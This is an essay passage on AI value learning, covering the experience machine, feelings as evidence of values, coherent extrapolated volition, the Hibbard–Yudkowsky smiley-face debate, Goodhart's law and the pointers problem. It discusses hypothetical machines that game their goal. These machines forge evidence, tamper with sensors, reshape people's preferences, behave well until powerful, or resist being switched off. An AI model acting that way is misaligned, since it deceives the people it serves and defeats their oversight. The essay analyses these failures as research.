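David Chalmers, who co-edited the survey of philosophers, argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds can be real. He holds that virtual objects are real objects made of computer processes, so a person who builds a virtual house has really built something. If he is right, a life in a virtual world need not be an illusion, and refusing it because it isn't real would be a mistake.

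In 1989 Nozick mentioned the question of whether the machine's experiences might constitute a real world, but set it aside as metaphysics. Some of his reasons for refusing to plug in don't depend on the answer. Someone in his machine has chosen or accepted a programme of experiences in advance, and he suspects that she no longer makes any free choices. A virtual world in which people make decisions and meet one another would avoid this objection and much of his objection to being alone in an illusion.

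Even if everything in the machine is real in Chalmers's sense, it may not be what the person wanted. The parent wants their own child to be well. A simulated child who writes cheerful letters may be a real computer process, or even a real mind, but the parent's child would still be ill.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) again argues that status quo bias leads people to avoid the machine, and adds that a dislike of risk may too. As support, he cites virtual environments such as Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment. This shows that people can care about what happens in a simulated place. But Second Life users know where they are, and other people control many of the characters they meet, so they still have much of what Nozick thought the machine would take away.

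### From valuing reality to what matters

Even if the experiments had shown beyond doubt that most people value contact with reality for its own sake, it would not follow that reality is good for everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares reality to wealth, which most people value, though someone who doesn't value it isn't necessarily mistaken. Defenders of Nozick's argument have to say that the best explanation for so many people valuing reality is that it really is good for them.

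Nozick thought that being connected to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He therefore did not claim that the machine is bad for people because it fails to give them what they desire. Hedonists can explain this desire in other ways, such as by habit or the usefulness of true beliefs. If any of these explanations is as good as his, the majority's preference doesn't refute hedonism about well-being.

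Much weaker premises are enough to support the claim that people have values that their feelings don't capture. "Matters" can mean "matters to the person", which makes the third premise close to a truism, because what a person values for its own sake does matter to them. The claim also requires only that some people value reality, so the 13 per cent of philosophers who would enter the machine don't count against it, although they do count against the view that everybody values reality most.

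Changing the question also changes which answers count as errors. In Löhr's study, one philosopher who chose reality wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". In a debate about well-being, this answer counts as an error because it concerns what the philosopher owes to other people rather than what would be best for the philosopher, so researchers testing hedonism have good reason to discard it. But it is probably the most informative answer in the study for someone trying to find out what this person values.

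De Lazari-Radek and Singer raise a similar difficulty for versions that compare two lives with identical experiences. They suggest that people prefer the real life because it contributes something to the world, which makes it morally better without making it better for the person living it. If they are right, this preference is compatible with hedonism about well-being. But the person comparing the lives still wants something to be true of the world, even though it makes no difference to the experiences in either life.

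Status quo bias has to be treated somewhat differently. If a man refuses to enter the machine because he wants to keep his own friends, his preference deserves respect. But if he would keep any life simply because he was already living it, he might consider this a flaw in his judgement once he noticed it. Asking him only whether he would enter isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### What a satisfaction predictor would recommend

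Suppose a woman is offered a place in Nozick's machine and knows exactly what it would be like. She agrees that she would be happier inside and would never discover the truth, but she refuses because she wants to raise her actual daughter. A predictor of her satisfaction while living each outcome would rank the machine higher, even if her real life rated 7 out of 10 and life in the machine only 7.1, because her wish for reality is not part of the calculation. In the table's notation, she enters only if g is greater than r + b, whereas the predictor ranks the machine higher whenever g is greater than zero.

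As with the billionaire's pill, her later reports would not reveal that the advice was bad, because once inside she would believe she was raising her daughter. The predictor would also recommend staying for life over the short visit Nozick was willing to allow, as long as the machine was even slightly more pleasant than reality.

Predicting how she feels when she considers the offer would probably do better, because that feeling depends partly on the fact that she would leave her daughter behind. But it also depends on how familiar her present life is. A designer who wanted to separate these two influences could ask her De Brigard's question as well as Nozick's. If she would refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it, familiarity may explain both answers. If she would refuse to enter but would leave a pleasant life inside it to find a daughter she had never met, she wants something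 that the machine can't give her.

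## What feelings reveal about a person's values

The woman who refused the experience machine would have been happier inside it, but her dismay at the thought of leaving her daughter was good evidence of what she valued. Feelings can even be better evidence than choices. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which young children see a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and get the one they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats, although they understand the rule. A machine that learned only from their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats. The researchers didn't report how the children felt afterwards, but Sotala presumes they weren't happy. If so, a machine that also watched their faces could have avoided the mistake.

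### How the brain might store value

Sotala suggests that feelings are informative because the brain uses them to store value. His idea comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards. The theory distinguishes the reward an agent gets at one moment from the value of a situation, which is all the reward the agent can expect from then on. Roughly,

V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …],

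where s is the situation, the r's are the rewards that follow it, and E means the average over what might happen, given how the agent behaves. To a hungry person, standing in front of a full fridge has a high value even though it isn't yet rewarding.

An agent can't learn the value of every situation separately, so it has to group similar ones together. Sotala thinks humans do this with concepts. A concept such as "home" covers many situations that have led to rewards, and it becomes associated with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which psychologists call affect. He proposes that human values are concepts of this kind that people have come to value for their own sake, and that affect at least partly encodes how much people value them.

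In several studies he cites, feelings change as estimates of value should. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt, they start to want it even before they have tasted it in that state. Bad feelings also spread from an event to whatever tends to come before it. Someone who avoids the zoo for fear of snakes may become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest going. A learning algorithm does something similar when it passes the value of one situation back to the situations that lead to it.

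This evidence is consistent with the proposal but doesn't establish it. Sotala calls his focus on affect a preliminary conjecture, because people can want things without liking them, and he chose liking on the intuition that wanting alone is closer to compulsion. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying values with the rewards or expected values that a brain represents is incomplete. Her title suggests also looking at which possibilities a person considers at all. For example, a mother who would never think of reading her daughter's diary may have no feeling about it for a machine to detect, even though respecting her daughter's privacy may be one of her firmest values.

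If Sotala is even partly right, feelings can carry information about things a person will never perceive, because a parent's feelings attach to the concept of their child being well.

### The watch and the time

Feelings can be evidence of what people value, but it would be a mistake to infer that people value the feelings themselves. Similarly, a traveller who checks her watch to see whether she will catch her train cares about the position of the hands only as evidence of the time. Turning them back ten minutes wouldn't help her catch the train.

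In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on aligning AI with human values, propose that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about a person's values. They start from the observation that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them, much as they revise other beliefs. On this view, somebody who tries sailing and is miserable has learned something about what she values, but it doesn't follow that her only goal is to avoid misery.

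Treating a feeling as evidence also means that another explanation for it can weaken it. Suppose that a man feels dread when he considers a job offer, and that he previously thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the job conflicted with his values. On a normal day, he would feel such dread 80 per cent of the time if it did conflict and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. The dread raises the probability of a conflict to

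(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 per cent.

Suppose instead that he hasn't slept, and that without sleep he would feel dread 90 per cent of the time if the job conflicted with his values and 70 per cent of the time if it didn't. The same calculation then gives only a 36 per cent chance that the job conflicts with his values. The numbers are invented, but they show why he might reasonably ignore a strong feeling. A machine that recorded his dread but not his lack of sleep would draw the wrong conclusion.

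The watch may be too simple a comparison, because there is a correct time whether or not anyone owns a watch. Wentworth and Lorell say that values are fictional in the sense that Harry Potter is. People can learn about him and be wrong about him, but they only see him through words or a screen, and there is no physical Harry Potter behind these. Likewise, people only learn about their values through the brain's reward signals. This leaves it unclear what makes a belief about one's values correct when the signals conflict. But the signals are still distinct from the values they are evidence of, just as breaking a television wouldn't change anything about Harry Potter.

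### Telling the parent about the forgery

Some feelings reveal a person's values better than others. The parent's feeling when considering world B reflects the forgery, but the satisfaction they would feel while living in it doesn't. According to a theory of emotion that Sotala draws on, emotions follow from how people evaluate a situation. Sadness, for example, can come from judging that something valued is gone, and events that don't physically resemble each other can cause it. The parent can feel sad about the illness without witnessing it, just by believing it is real or vividly imagining it.

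However, the feeling a person has when considering an outcome can depend only on what the description includes. Let d(w) be the description of world w that the person hears, and C(d(w)) the feeling it produces. An advertisement for world B could consist only of the true statement that a cheerful letter arrives every month. The same advertisement is true of world A, so d(A) = d(B) and C is equal for both. The proof against using satisfaction while living an outcome then applies here too, with the description in place of the experience.

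So the person needs true information that includes the facts that matter to them. To choose those facts, a machine would seem to need to know already what the parent values. It can partly avoid this circularity by changing one fact at a time. If the parent's feeling changes when the machine adds that the letters are forged, but not when it adds that they are in blue ink, the forgery is probably relevant. But no machine could test every fact this way, and it might miss the one that matters.

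The person also has to take the information in. Someone who skims a page about world B may react to the cheerful letters and miss the illness. Mood matters too, since people walking alone at night can dread streets they find comfortable by day. Some of that fear may be a sensible response to danger, so a machine shouldn't discard it automatically, but it should check whether the feeling returns in daylight before treating it as a lasting preference. Whoever writes the description must not try to produce a particular feeling. A seller of forged letters could mention the illness in a subordinate clause and spend a page on the parent's joy when the letters arrive.

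How a person feels when considering an outcome is a poor guide to their tastes and other matters of pure enjoyment. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may feel nothing when somebody describes it and love it at the first bite. In such cases, a prediction of how the person would feel during the experience is more useful.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Feelings also seem to represent quantities poorly. The best-known evidence comes from a survey about migratory ducks and geese dying in ponds of waste oil in the central United States. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people at two shopping malls how much their households would pay for wire nets to cover the ponds, a method economists call contingent valuation. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Most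 of these people would never see the birds, so the survey was about their preferences about the state of the world.

| Birds saved | Respondents | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

People offered to pay about 10 per cent more to save a hundred times as many birds, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The answers varied widely, so the true gap between the largest and smallest programmes is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts it between −$21 and +$37. Even at the top of that range, people would be paying less than 50 per cent more for the largest programme. The researchers excluded 29 per cent of the original answers, mainly because people gave no number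 or refused to pay as a protest, but they report that other ways of cleaning the data gave similar results.

One explanation is that people respond to an image, perhaps of a single bird soaked in oil, and the image is the same whichever number they read. This is a conjecture, because the survey didn't measure feelings. Respondents may instead have wanted to support a good cause, or thought that oil companies shouldn't leave ponds uncovered however many birds die. Someone who objects to uncovered ponds for that reason could give the same answer to all three versions without making a mistake. Giving the same answer is harder to defend for someone whose concern is the birds.

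Exxon paid for the research after its tanker, the *Exxon Valdez*, spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. At the time, the company expected the government to use similar surveys to calculate how much it owed. The researchers say that Exxon didn't influence the results. William Desvousges wrote in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass the test and the result surprised him. In 1993, a panel of experts convened by a US government agency recommended that researchers using such surveys show that the answers change with the size of the damage.

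Supporters of these surveys readily concede that insensitivity to scale occurs but dispute how general it is, according to *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, a reply by the economist Richard Carson. (Economists call this insensitivity to "scope", which is unrelated to the philosophers' scope problem.) Critics had claimed that few tests with separate groups existed besides those by Exxon and Kahneman, but Carson counts more than 30. The OECD notes that governments use the method widely and that thousands of studies exist, but also that the economist Jerry Hausman, a critic since the 1990s, called it "hopeless" in 2012.

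Kevin Boyle, one of the bird researchers, later pointed out that each respondent saw only one number, whereas shoppers can compare products. He cites a study in which people who chose between alternatives were more sensitive to quantity than people who valued a single option. A machine could therefore show or simulate both programmes side by side. The comparison should help it learn that saving 200,000 birds is better than saving 2,000, but is less likely to reveal how much better, because there is no reason to think that people can feel a hundred times as sorry. To decide how to divide money between birds and hospitals, a machine would need people's views about numbers as well as their reactions to pictures.

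### What a better-informed person would want

Many of these errors would disappear if the person knew more and had longer to think, so one could try to predict what the person would endorse then instead of how they feel now. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why giving Fred box A wouldn't help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would later wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

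These reasons all favour the same box in Yudkowsky's example, but they don't have to. If box A holds a glass imitation that Fred will never detect, he won't feel disappointment or regret. The last two reasons still favour box B, because they depend on what he wanted and what he would choose if he knew the facts.

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind, which is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, to the extent that their wishes agreed. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though the thought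 of Steve's death might now satisfy Fred.

He also names three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. "Spread" means it is hard to predict what the person would want. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. All three should make the AI more cautious about bringing something about than about preventing it. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can yet understand, that might be a reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to fill people's lives with it.

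Philosophers had developed similar ideas, called full-information accounts, which hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her options and what each would be like. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces these accounts to John Stuart Mill's test, which relies on the preferences of people acquainted with both options, and lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed them. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. A fully informed version of her would presumably advise against the marriage.

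### The adviser may be a stranger

A fully informed adviser may have little in common with the person she advises. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers choices such as a religious or a secular life, or a life in business or the arts. A person will come to value some of the activities of whichever life she chooses, and Rosati asks how anyone could compare the desires she would have as these different people. An adviser who had lived as a nun and then as a banker might judge convent life as a banker would, and reversing the order might reverse her advice. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati objects that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. If the adviser's recommendation doesn't appeal to the actual woman even after a full explanation, it is hard to see why it should have authority over her.

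Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who needs years of education before he can say how to design an AI, and asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of the people he might become. His measure of distance partly answers this. He thinks people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, but he allows an AI to go further because it differs from a human helper. Yet the rule for humans also seems a good one for a machine trying to find out what a person values now. The machine can easily check a prediction that Fred would want box B by showing him the diamond, but it can't check with him a prediction about who he would be after decades of study, and that may be a prediction about somebody else's values.

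### Choosing how to idealise

The other objection concerns the method. David Enoch, whose argument Sobel reports, also compares idealisation to checking a watch's battery. The check makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't be a defect. In the same way, Enoch argues, anyone who thinks that desires *make* things good for people has no reason to prefer improved desires to actual ones, except to get answers that already seemed right for other reasons.

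Sobel replies that the improvement gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream somebody likes best, an experimenter might have her clean her palate between flavours and taste them in different orders, and nobody has to know beforehand which one she will prefer. Enoch responds in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply is convincing about information, but coherent extrapolated volition changes more than what people know. Yudkowsky wants it to include the social forces that make people nicer, and says it may leave out influences such as appealing trash television. Those are value judgments, and a designer who admired toughness would make different ones. Yudkowsky's answer is to extrapolate people as they would wish, first asking whether Fred wants a given desire to count. However, today's Fred and the improved Fred may disagree about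 that, and choosing which of them to ask is a further value judgment. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about views that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for them, concludes that hypothetical selves can't settle what a person should value unless the person lets them.

Enoch's objection is less of a problem for a machine that uses idealisation only to gather evidence. The machine can treat a person's informed reaction as a more reliable guide to their values, just as a watch with a good battery is a more reliable guide to the time. The designer still has to choose which corrections to make. Correcting a false belief about a box is easy to defend, but making someone kinder is hard to justify unless they have asked for it.

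### Weighing a feeling against everything else

Suppose a student has applied to law school, gives sensible reasons for wanting to be a lawyer and says on reflection that she stands by the plan. The school rejects her, and she feels relieved. Only that feeling counts against law. A machine would be acting too soon if it ranked outcomes by predicted feelings and steered her away from law at once, or if it ignored feelings and helped her apply again.

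The relief could mean that the plan was her parents' idea and she never wanted it. She might also be glad that the waiting is over, or that she won't have to borrow the money. A machine could separate these explanations by asking her to imagine getting a letter tomorrow that offers her a place with all her fees paid. If the thought disappoints her, neither the waiting nor the money explains the relief. She might still decide that law is worth doing and that she is just frightened. If she decides this knowing about the relief and what probably caused it, her judgment should normally count for more than the feeling.

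The machine should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose relief and a half-hearted application are each four times as likely if she doesn't want to be a lawyer as if she does. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds that she doesn't by sixteen. But if she was exhausted all winter, that could explain both, and together they might be only slightly stronger evidence than either alone. Her feelings, choices and stated reasons all come from the same person, often in the same mood, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and the machine would learn more by asking her again in the spring.

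## What goes wrong when a machine maximises predicted satisfaction

A machine can treat the student's relief as evidence of what she values and weigh it against other evidence, but one built to produce as much relief as possible has no reason to check whether the relief reflects what she values. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed making human feelings the goal of machines far more intelligent than people.

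Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would fail because rules are always ambiguous. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love of humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into much more intelligent ones, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they weren't. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values.

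Hibbard noticed one flaw himself. A machine that maximises average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people rate their lives at 8 and one at 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 when the tenth person dies. He said the machine should instead love people as a mother loves her children, valuing each of them and helping those who need it.

### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky thought the plan would be fatal. In an email exchange in May 2003, he argued that a euphoria drug would satisfy the machine's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The plan would seem to work until the machine was powerful enough to make them.

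In his emailed answer, Hibbard (2003) said that an intelligent machine's model of the world would link happiness with things like family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with things like loneliness and drug addiction. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, and that his own model of the world never leads him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

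This example counts against his proposal. If the sound were all he wanted, the tape recording would be an easy way to get it. He rejects the tape because he wants his wife to be happy, and the sound is evidence that she is. He does have a point that learning can turn a simple reward into a richer value, since babies start by responding to warmth and milk and come to love their mothers. But nothing in his proposal ensures that a machine would develop in the same way, and he had told engineers to make predicted happiness itself the machine's value.

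Three years later, Yudkowsky used the plan as an example in a draft book chapter on the risks of AI. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also respond to a tiny smiley-face picture, and whether a superintelligent machine with that network as its goal would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In a passage quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he suggested that the machine could do this once it had the technology.

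Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because it assumes a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human face. In a June 2006 email titled *Re: Two draft papers*, he predicted that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email the next day that a machine can't review its code and reject it if the code does the wrong thing. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. Filling the galaxy with smiley faces looks stupid to people because they wanted something else. He also pointed out that a young AI can't make microscopic faces, so nobody will have taught it that they don't count as smiles. By the time it can make them, it will be too late to correct it.

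*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why labelled examples alone don't determine which concept a machine learns. Suppose engineers label photographs of smiles as positive and photographs of frowns, cats and boats as negative. The concept "smiling person" fits all these labels, but so does "anything shaped like a smile". The number of concepts that fit is usually enormous. Even for black-and-white images of three pixels, there are 2³ = 8 possible images and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Labels for five of the images still leave 2³ = 8 ways to sort the other three. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and no realistic set of labels could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. How a machine classifies the rest depends on how it generalises, which may differ from how the engineers would.

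Yudkowsky then supposes that the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. He thinks the machine would behave well while it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, and would later wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This objection is stronger than the one about smiley faces because it doesn't depend on the machine mistaking something else for a smile.

Hibbard revised his plan in 2004 so that machines would keep learning what counts as happiness, using people's agreement as reinforcement. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could manufacture agreement too.

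### What better concepts change

Neural networks now easily tell drawings from human faces, and a language model can explain why nobody would want a galaxy full of smiley faces. Hibbard was right that machines would learn such distinctions, and Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated how much they could learn from examples. In *Magical Categories* he ridiculed the idea of training a neural network to play chess using winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo included a network trained on human games and on games against itself. Without looking ahead, this network won 85 per cent of its games against a strong open-source program.

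The change matters because in 2008 Yudkowsky thought the real problem was communication, in that no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". That problem shrinks as machines get better at learning such boundaries from ordinary text and pictures.

Understanding what people want is different from pursuing it. In *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit studying AI safety, replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A con artist, for example, may understand his victims well without wanting to help them.

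Muehlhauser's reply only partly answers Hibbard's 2001 plan, in which engineers first train the recogniser and then make its learned concept of happiness the machine's goal. That concept has to be good enough when the engineers install it, because anything the machine learns later about people's wishes doesn't change its goal. Modern recognisers would be a much better starting point than any Hibbard could have had then.

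A system trained to recognise happiness could still fail when a powerful machine searches for whatever scores highest. An image classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs can misidentify one after changes too small for a person to see, and the search may find many inputs of this kind. The recogniser may also have learned what looks happy to the people who labelled its examples, in which case it would give a high score to someone convincingly pretending to be happy.

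By 2012 Hibbard no longer thought that happiness was the right target. He told Muehlhauser that maximising pleasure was not an accurate summary of human values, and that reasonable people would reject a universe filled with tiny minds in constant bliss. A machine that recognised happiness perfectly would therefore still have the wrong goal.

### A machine that is right about every feeling

Suppose a machine has to choose one of 100 options for someone. For 98 of them, felt satisfaction (S) equals how much the person values the outcome (U), and the best of these scores 8. The other two conceal something bad, as the forged letters do. The person would feel wonderful living with either, but would be appalled to learn the facts.

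| Option | S | U |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 98 ordinary options | 8 | 8 |
| Either of the two concealed failures | 9 | 1 |

The machine predicts S perfectly for all 100 options, and its scores match the person's values for 98 of them. It chooses the option with the highest S, which is a concealed failure, so the person gets an outcome worth 1 instead of 8. If the ordinary options are worth 5 on average, a random choice would average (98 × 5 + 2 × 1)/100 = 4.92, so the machine does much worse than chance.

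Testing might not reveal the problem, because a random check of 20 of the options will miss both failures 64 per cent of the time. Asking people afterwards how they feel won't reveal the failures either, as with the billionaire's pill. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes a similar trap, in which a machine trained on examples of happy people starts by making people smile, which looks like experimental proof that the method works.

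Considering more options makes a bad choice more likely. Suppose each option a machine finds has a 2 per cent chance of being a concealed failure with S = 9, and no ordinary option scores above 8. The machine picks a concealed failure whenever it finds one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ if it considers n options.

| Options considered | Chance of picking a concealed failure |
|---|---|
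| 5 | 10% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 500 | Over 99.99% |

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy tends to stop being a good measure when somebody optimises it. Demski (2021) says in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* that an approximate value function is therefore almost never good enough.

The example assumes that ordinary options never score above 8. In practice, a wider search also finds better ordinary options, so the result depends on whether these or the options that involve concealment reach the highest scores first. When the machine is choosing a restaurant, there may be little worth concealing, and it may do well. Concealment has the advantage when it is easier than solving the problem, as when a letter can be forged in an afternoon but curing the child may be impossible.

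The machine could instead use how the person feels when considering each option, but it would then select options whose descriptions *look* good, which Demski calls the problem of siren worlds. A weak machine that considers five plans may never find a misleading one, but a powerful machine could find the plan whose summary is most appealing for reasons unrelated to the plan's merits.

### Making people easier to satisfy

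A machine can also get high scores without concealing anything, by changing what satisfies people. By 2008, Hibbard had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction" as the AI's goal, but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he admitted that an AI with this goal would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He added that this made the argument about smiley faces moot.

Suppose a woman wants to become a good pianist. By her present values, a future in which she practises and plays well is worth 8, and one in which she watches television all day is worth 2. The machine could help her practise, or it could alter her so that television leaves her completely content. She would then rate the television future at 10. If the machine scores each future by the values she would have in it, it alters her, because 10 is more than 8. If it scores both futures by her present values,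 it helps her practise, because 8 is more than 2.

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard adopted the rule about present values in a new design. The machine would simulate each person as they are now, and the simulated person would explore a visualisation of a possible future and rate it from 0 to 1. Changing people later would no longer raise the score. The machine would also count only the people who existed when the scoring rule was set, so it would gain nothing by creating new people who were easier to please. A curve applied to the ratings would give extra weight to improvements for the worst off. This was Hibbard's mathematical version of the mother's love he had described in 2001.

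The rule has a drawback, because people also change their values for good reasons, such as learning something or having children. Hibbard suggested updating the values periodically, but acknowledged that this might be risky too. Demski considers a machine that always serves a person's current values. Its goal changes whenever her values do, so it may undo what it did earlier. A machine that kept serving the values she had when she switched it on would be more consistent, but it might stop her from switching it off after she had changed her mind.

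Demski also discusses an idea he attributes to Stuart Armstrong, that the machine should ignore its influence on people's values when it plans. It would then have no reason to manipulate them, but its predictions would be wrong. If Sally and Ben are equally easy to influence and hear the same remark, a machine that treats only Sally as immune will expect them to react differently. It also isn't clear how to tell manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

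In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compares his design with that of computer scientist Stuart Russell, who suggested that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. Both warn against using AI to engineer people's preferences. Hibbard leaves open how people today would rate futures in which their values had changed. The pianist might welcome a future in which she had come to love jazz, yet hate the one with the television, so a machine would need to know what she thinks of the change itself.

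### What people's values refer to

Scoring futures by present values also requires the machine to know what those values are about. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, sets out the difficulty using an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and chooses whichever action a gives the highest expected utility,

E[u(X) | a],

where X stands for the variables in her model and the expectation uses her own beliefs. She observes a few of these variables directly, such as the light reaching her eyes. Most are latent, which means that she infers them from what she observes. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables in this sense. For the parent, the words on the page are observed and the child's health is latent.

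Wentworth's main claim is that people's utility depends mostly on latent variables in their models of the world. It depends on the variables' actual values, not on people's estimates of them, which is why the parent rejects the forged letters. But some of these variables may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out what each variable refers to in the world, if anything, and to turn the answer into a goal for a machine.

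To show what can happen without a solution, he imagines an AI that learns people's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. People notice it only when the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, and they rank those worlds low. They rank the other worlds with a genocide about as high as peaceful ones. The AI concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news, and it favours worlds where such killings go unreported.

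Worlds with unreported killings can get good rankings without anyone planning a deception, because the pictures leave out most of each world and the AI hasn't yet learned which omissions matter. Like the two concealed failures among the 100 options, these worlds rank well for a reason unrelated to how good they are.

Watching what people do wouldn't fill the gap. Suppose a woman's utility is the sum f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …, where each Xᵢ is how a different person is doing. If her action affects only the third person, she can choose by comparing values of f₃ alone. She may value the happiness of somebody on another continent whom she has never thought about, but if nothing she does affects that person, her choices contain no evidence that she does.

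### Ghosts and depression

Demski separates Wentworth's problem from several others that people tend to confuse with it. One is that people lack the brainpower to evaluate a whole world. Another is that even unlimited data about behaviour fits more than one set of values. A man who eats porridge every morning might like porridge and be good at getting it, or hate it and be extraordinarily bad at avoiding it. According to Demski, Armstrong showed that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out such reversals. Wentworth's problem is mostly a mismatch of concepts, which could remain even if a machine knew a person's values and beliefs exactly.

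Some readers thought the ghost example posed no problem, since a machine needn't do anything for ghosts that don't exist. Demski therefore imagines people who justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If these people learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep their old rules, drop everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction, so a machine that only predicted that reaction could serve them badly. A commenter replied that most of such people's values, including protecting their families, wouldn't really depend on ghosts. This is probably true of most real people with such beliefs, but the machine would still need a way to identify which of their values do depend on ghosts.

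Depression is a more realistic example. Demski notes that many psychologists think it is a set of problems, such as low mood and poor sleep, that reinforce one another, although people speak of it as a single hidden condition that causes them. Suppose people ask an AI to get rid of depression, and the AI has a detailed model of these problems but no concept of depression. It would be a disaster if the AI tried to convince people that depression had been cured. It would also be a waste if the AI gave up its better model and used the cruder human one.

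Demski suggests that the AI should use models that people believe track the things they care about. The AI's estimate should match the truth, and people should have good grounds for thinking that it does. If engineers instead aimed for the AI's estimate to match people's own, the AI could succeed by fooling people. He compares relying on such models to trusting an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed somebody is over one's own. Similarly, the parent could trust a doctor who has examined the child over any number of letters. This is a good goal, but people would still need a way to find out whether an AI deserved the trust they give the doctor.

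### Scoring the world instead of the evidence

Hibbard's 2012 design includes a partial defence against machines that deceive themselves. A machine that scores its own observations can get a perfect score by tampering with its sensors. Hibbard instead defines utility over the hidden states in the machine's model of its environment:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) u₀(h, z),

where h is the record of everything the machine has done and observed, z is one possible history of the hidden states, and the sum covers every z consistent with the record.

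With the earlier numbers for the parent, Hibbard's formula gives a score of 9 when the letter arrives in the ordinary way. If the machine forges the letter, the forgery is part of h, so the letter is no evidence about the child. The score stays at 5, and the machine gains nothing by forging. A machine that scored only the letter would give both cases the same score.

Someone still has to specify which hidden states count as the child being well. The machine's model is the program that best combines brevity with accuracy about its observations, and no part of that program has to correspond neatly to a child. This is the pointers problem again. Hibbard tries to avoid it by asking the simulated people to rate the futures they explore. But they explore each future only briefly, so they could miss an unreported genocide, just as the people looking at pictures did.

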